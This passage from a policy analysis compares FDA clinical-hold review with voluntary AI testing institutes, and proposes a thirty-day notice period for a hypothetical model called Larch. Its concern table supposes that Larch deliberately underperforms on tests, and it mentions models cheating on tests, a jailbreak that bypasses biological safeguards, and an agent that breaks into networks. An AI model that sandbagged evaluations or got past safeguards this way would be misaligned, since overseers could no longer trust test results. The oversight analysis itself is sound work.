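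OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set area of work. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator who works inside a company can see a model while it is still in training, rather than waiting for the company to send a finished version a few weeks before launch. That should make it easier to raise problems while they are still easy to fix. Like the institutes, though, the evaluator has access only because the company agreed to it. The right to request a delay in publication matters too. A short delay gives OpenAI time to repair a security flaw before attackers read about it, but if the delay runs past the release date, customers will start using the model before they can read the evaluator's warning.

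## Whether early engagement with AI testing institutes could do the same work

FDA reviewers and AI testers do much the same job when they talk with companies. They point out a problem and see what the company does about it. But FDA reviewers work under rules and habits that AI testing institutes mostly lack. The table lists eight that could explain why sponsors listen to FDA. FDA has all eight at once, so their separate effects are hard to measure, and the last column is a judgment based on the evidence on INDs.

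| Condition | Do AI testing institutes have it in December 2026? | How much it seems to matter at FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory wait | No. US developers can volunteer up to thirty days | Quite a lot, because it guarantees some time to talk |
| Power to stop | No, although the US government has limited some models | A great deal when the fix is slow, less when it is quick |
| Stated grounds for stopping | No | Moderately, because they help a sponsor refuse an improper request |
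| Duty to discuss first | No, but discussion is their main tool | A little, because FDA can still raise a problem very late |
| Full access to data | Partly, as far as the developer agrees | A great deal, because FDA can order a hold over missing data |
| Accepted test standards | Partly for hacking, much less for other dangers | A great deal, because they give both sides something to argue from |
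| Repeated dealings | Yes, often several times a year | Moderately, and mostly for companies with many drugs |
| Written record | Partly, with no general duty to publish | Little in any one trial, but outsiders cannot judge the system without it |

A compulsory wait would help even an AI testing institute that had no power to block a release. If FDA lost its power to order holds, a toxicologist would still have thirty days to tell the gout company that its starting dose was too high, and a careful company would probably listen. The June 2026 executive order made the wait for AI developers only voluntary. Still, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider leaving up to thirty days for government access in their release schedules, so waiting could become routine.

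Access to data matters partly because withholding it has different consequences for drug sponsors and AI developers. A sponsor that leaves out an animal study risks a clinical hold, while a developer that withholds a version of its model from a testing institute risks very little, because the testers cannot report a danger they had no chance to find.

Test standards are another large gap. The gout company and FDA may disagree about a safety factor, but both know how to convert a dose for dogs into a dose for people. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that drug reviewers have long experience of measuring harms such as liver damage, while AI testers have no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objected that the severe-risk tests, outside audits and safety conditions for government purchases in OpenAI's federal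 blueprint all depend on methods that do not yet exist.

Hacking is the main exception, since a model either gets through a simulated network or doesn't. The National Security Agency keeps its hacking test classified, which makes the test harder to game but also the result harder for a developer to dispute.

### Pressure without a hold power

Neither institute can stop a release, but an American developer cannot assume that refusing the government is safe. In early June 2026, the federal government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. This restriction worked much like a partial hold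 for everyone else.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the federal framework as voluntary in name only. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says that the government used the framework within weeks to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Britain's AISI is the better example of truly voluntary testing.

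The White House probably could not lawfully turn this pressure into a licensing system. A commentary in Just Security argues that doing so would require a statute, existing or new, and that courts would quickly block any attempt without one. But a court can act only if somebody sues. Drug companies seldom sue FDA, and an AI developer that wants federal contracts may be just as reluctant.

The government has also not told the public what would justify limiting a model. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Stan reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), that the companies that have read the framework are mainly large ones. A small developer would find it hard to tell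 a proper request from an improper one.

### Information and threats

An AI testing institute can change what a developer does by giving it new information or by attaching consequences to refusal. Information is enough when the developer had missed a problem and wants to avoid the harm. A developer that already knows about the problem and has accepted the risk is unlikely to change course unless refusal has consequences.

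Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed its plans because of new information or government pressure. Suppose a sponsor lowers its starting dose from 40 to 18 after a call from FDA. If the original dose was an arithmetic error, the sponsor only needed to be told. If the sponsor had chosen 40 deliberately and still disagreed with the reviewer, it probably gave way because of the threatened hold. In the AI cases, OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent after a government report looks like a response to information, and its limited release of GPT-5.6 looks like a response to pressure.

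The threat of a veto can also produce information. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company runs more tests than it otherwise would because the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the company does. The company may therefore already have learned more about its drug by the time it first talks to FDA.

But the threat of being blocked can also make companies less open. OpenAI gave AISI unfinished safeguards to attack, and might have been slower to do so if AISI could have used the results to stop the release. Fear may also keep some sponsors from talking to FDA, but they have no other agency to go to, whereas a developer can decline to work with an institute.

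### The decision rule when nobody can order a hold

A sponsor that cares only about time would refuse a change if it would delay the trial longer than the expected hold. When a testing institute has no power to impose a hold, a developer following the same rule would refuse any change that delayed it by a day. Developers have made such changes, so they must weigh other consequences of refusing.

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Larch, and each day of delay would cost it $5 million. An institute finds a weakness and asks for a fix. The company estimates what it could lose by refusing:

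| Possible cost of refusing | Chance | Loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness leads to a serious incident, with lawsuits and lost customers | 3% | $1 billion | $30 million |
| The institute's warning becomes public and damages the company's reputation | 20% | $50 million | $10 million |
| The company loses a government contract | 10% | $200 million | $20 million |
| Congress passes a stricter law | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million |

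The expected cost of refusing totals $80 million, equivalent to 16 days of delay, so the company should agree to a ten-day fix and refuse a 40-day one. If the institute could order a hold, and refusing carried an 80% chance of a 60-day hold, the hold alone would add 48 days of expected delay. The company should then accept the 40-day fix as well.

With these invented numbers, hold power changes nothing for fixes that take less than 16 days, because the company would agree to them anyway, but it matters for slower fixes.

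Some of the deterrents in the table are also unreliable. The US center has stopped publishing its research, so a developer that ignores the center may face little publicity. A written warning could help injured people win a lawsuit, which gives the developer a reason to fix the problem but also a reason not to ask for testing. The threat of legislation is weaker than it looks, because a stricter law would burden every developer, while a company that releases without delay keeps all the extra sales.

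### The best case for voluntary testing

A strong argument for leaving testing voluntary is that developers and institutes usually want the same thing. No company wants its model to help someone build a biological weapon. If an institute mostly finds problems that the developer didn't know about and can fix in days, it needs skilled testers and early access more than legal power. Developers can also fix an online model after release.

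Giving a testing institute formal power could do harm while models can still cheat on the tests. An institute that had to defend its tests in court might keep using a bad one because it was already official. False alarms would also keep a useful model from people who need it, including those who defend networks. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* favors voluntary testing, shared information and fast responses to concrete threats, partly because an approval process might be an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

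The FDA evidence gives this argument some support, since many clinical holds concern missing paperwork. But the fixes in the best AI examples seem to have taken little time, so they are good evidence only that developers accept advice that is quick to follow.

### When delay is expensive

A delay takes up a much larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra within 89 days, so a thirty-day wait would have taken up about a third of Astra's time as OpenAI's newest model. The same wait is about 0.4% of a twenty-year drug patent.

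The company also doesn't bear all of the harm. If an incident with Larch would cost other people $10 billion, a 3% chance of it is an expected loss of $300 million, which equals the cost of 60 days of delay. The company stops at 16 days because it counts only its own losses. This is the main reason to doubt that goodwill and reputation are enough, and it applies even if everyone at the company is honest and reasonably careful.

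Drug companies have a mixed record of keeping promises after FDA approves their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). Some of the unfinished studies may just have been slow. Still, a developer's promise to repair a model after release deserves similar caution, because the institute has even less leverage by then. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies have already broken some of their voluntary commitments.

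FDA itself once lacked a veto, because the 1906 drug law let it act only after a product was on sale. In 1937, a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. A brief conversation with a toxicologist might have prevented those deaths, but no rule required the company to have one. The next year, Congress required safety review before sale.

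Some developers will not take part. The federal framework leaves out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that a system built on cooperation was never likely to reach Chinese ones. The power to impose holds would not fully solve this either, because people can download models from abroad.

Voluntary engagement therefore seems likely to work for quick fixes, which FDA and sponsors also tend to settle without an order. For slow and expensive fixes, FDA can impose a clinical hold if negotiation fails, but the institutes have no comparable power.

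### Laws and bills that could delay a release

No US state law in the table below gives officials a power to delay a release, but all three bills in Congress would.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | None |
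| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | No fixed wait, but the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
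| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent evaluation, no binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent evaluation and approval before release | Release would wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards | Commerce secretary could block a release |

The state laws mostly make it easier to find out what went wrong. They also give a developer slightly more reason to follow advice, because it has to publish a safety plan that others can compare with its conduct. The fines are small next to the cost of delay. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than five hours of delay would cost Larch.

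The EU has gone further. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which equals the cost of 120 days of Larch's delay. Before asking, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make the developer's promises in it binding. FDA's rule is stronger in one respect, because the agency must normally try to discuss a problem before ordering a hold.

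The differences among the American bills matter a good deal for early engagement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing system. A developer would need government approval, whereas an IND sponsor can start if FDA does nothing. FRONTIER would let the government block a model but set no binding standard for judging it, which could leave developers guessing about the grounds. The original version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), centered on transparency, audits and incident reports.

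SAFE AI comes closest to giving a developer early contact with FDA-like reviewers, because evaluators would work inside the company and test models even before internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes a separate emergency power for "serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, or around July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

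Other proposals would give the government some control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit powerful models for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown power would do less for early engagement, since it applies mainly to emergencies after the model is running.

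Congress could still override state laws. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would do so, and DLA Piper (2026) warned of the same risk in a June draft called the Great American AI Act. None of the three bills in the table would override stronger state laws.

### What published comparisons with FDA conclude

Published comparisons have focused more on FDA's power to refuse approval than on its early meetings. Carpenter, whose history of FDA stresses its reputation, and Ezell define the core of the system as required testing plus a veto. Companies cooperate because much of their future profit depends on drugs the agency has yet to approve. This suggests that the same advice would have much less effect from an institute without a veto. That is probably right for slow fixes, but it does not explain why developers have repaired weaknesses that institutes found, even though the institutes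 had no veto.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that the conditions for an FDA-style veto over AI exist yet. A developer can change a model's abilities after approval by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. A regulator may not know a model exists, and the worst harms may be ones nobody has thought to test for. According to a commentary in Just Security, FDA is an imperfect fit for AI because a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula, which scientists can test.

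These objections are stronger against a permanent license than against a short notice period. FDA lets a Phase 1 trial begin if it finds no unreasonable risk within thirty days, which does not certify the drug as safe. A developer that changes its model substantially could give notice again, much as a sponsor submits a new protocol. Carpenter and Ezell leave room for such steps, since they argue that lighter regulation can teach regulators what a stricter system would need.

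*Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) considers FDA-style oversight for general-purpose models and describes FDA as approving the protocols that developers use for their tests. An AI institute could similarly agree on the tests in advance, so that a developer couldn't choose the easy ones afterward. "Approving" is a little strong for early drug trials, where FDA gives non-binding advice on animal studies and lets a trial protocol take effect unless it objects. This weaker arrangement may suit AI better for now, because an institute that had formally approved a bad test would find it awkward to reject the result.

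The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses more on what FDA learns. Remmelt (2024), under the same title, quotes its conclusion that the agency's rules are a good model for producing information as well as safe products. That lesson applies well to early engagement, because testers who have found a weakness in one company's model know to look for it in the next, even if confidentiality stops them from explaining why. The institute also argues in a memo on the FDA model that better record-keeping would give officials something to enforce later.

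In an earlier memo, the AI Now Institute (2024) warned that FDA's approach fits finished applications best and may be unworkable for the general-purpose models underneath them. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove a model safe in every use, but less so for a tester who checks only whether the model can break into a defended network. AI Now also wants regulators to judge both whether AI works and whether it is safe. In Phase 1, FDA mostly leaves the question of whether a drug works to the sponsor, so an early safety review of AI can probably skip that question too.

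### A thirty-day notice period for Larch

A notice period could use the FDA's default, under which the company may proceed unless the agency acts in time. Developers and an institute could adopt most of this arrangement by agreement, with developers publicly promising to respect a delay, and a law could make that promise binding. Suppose Larch's developer gives notice on Monday, March 1, 2027.

| Date | Day | Step |
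|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 1 | The developer provides the model with and without safeguards, its own test results, its release plan and a list of known problems |
| March 15 | 15 | Last day for the institute to raise concerns, in writing and with a published ground for each |
| March 22 | 22 | The developer replies with a fix, new evidence or a narrower release |
| March 26 | 26 | The institute finishes retesting and marks each concern as resolved, withdrawn or open |
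| March 30 | 30 | The institute's director decides whether to delay the release |
| March 31 | 31 | The developer may release Larch unless the director has delayed it |

The deadline for concerns is six days earlier than CBER's Day 21 target, to leave more time for the reply and retesting. After March 15, the institute could raise only problems it could not reasonably have found earlier, and the developer would have seven days to answer.

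The director could delay the release only if a concern was still open, fell under a published ground and met one of these tests:

- The testers reproduced the danger in the version planned for release, with its safeguards on. (For an open-weight model they would test without safeguards, because users can remove them.)
- The developer withheld access that the testers needed to check the danger.

A delay would end when the developer fixed the problem or removed the dangerous feature, and it would lapse after thirty days unless a court extended it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required short time limits and prompt court review when officials screen films before they are shown. Nobody knows whether courts would apply that rule to AI models, but a short delay that only a court can extend should be easier to defend than an open-ended licensing requirement.

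Suppose the institute raises four concerns about Larch:

| Concern | Developer's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak gets past the biological safeguards | Retrains the filter in six days | Resolved after 40 new attacks fail |
| Larch's agent can break into a defended network with safeguards on | Says that retraining would take 50 days, and offers to release Larch without the agent | Resolved by a narrower release |
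| Larch gives useful advice on a chemical weapon | Shows that the advice would not work | Withdrawn |
| Larch may deliberately do badly on some tests | Disagrees and sends more results | Left open, but the testers cannot reproduce it |

The developer can release Larch on March 31 without the agent. Forty failed attacks are reassuring but not conclusive, since a method that worked 7% of the time would still fail 40 times in a row about one time in twenty.

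The narrower release makes a slow fix cheaper. Delaying all of Larch for 50 days would cost $250 million. If the agent brings in a fifth of sales, leaving it out for that time costs $50 million, which is less than the $80 million expected cost of refusing. The developer should agree to leave it out even if the institute has no power to delay the release. The gout company could likewise drop its daily doses and still run the rest of its trial.

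The design does not cover the developer's own use of Larch before release, and an understaffed institute that missed the deadline would let dangerous models through. Developers would also need a rule for updates, such as giving new notice whenever retraining or a new tool raised a model's score on a dangerous task by more than a set amount, and releasing ordinary repairs immediately.

Each year, the institute would publish a count of what happened to every concern. An invented first year might look like this:

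| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Resolved by changing the model or its safeguards | 18 |
| Resolved by narrowing the release | 5 |
| Resolved by new evidence alone | 8 |
| Withdrawn by the institute | 7 |
| Ended because the developer canceled the release | 4 |
| Left open at release | 8 |
| **Total raised** | **50** |

In this example, 23 of the 50 concerns (46%) changed what the public received. FDA publishes no such figure for INDs. The count lists canceled releases separately so that they do not disappear from the record, as an IND withdrawn on Day 28 can. It would omit company names, but readers might guess some of them because there are so few large developers.

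The institute could also compare each concern with the list of known problems that the developer supplied on Day 1. If developers mostly fixed problems that were not on their lists, the testers' information was probably enough to prompt the fixes. If they also fixed many listed problems that they had planned to leave in the released model, pressure probably played a part.
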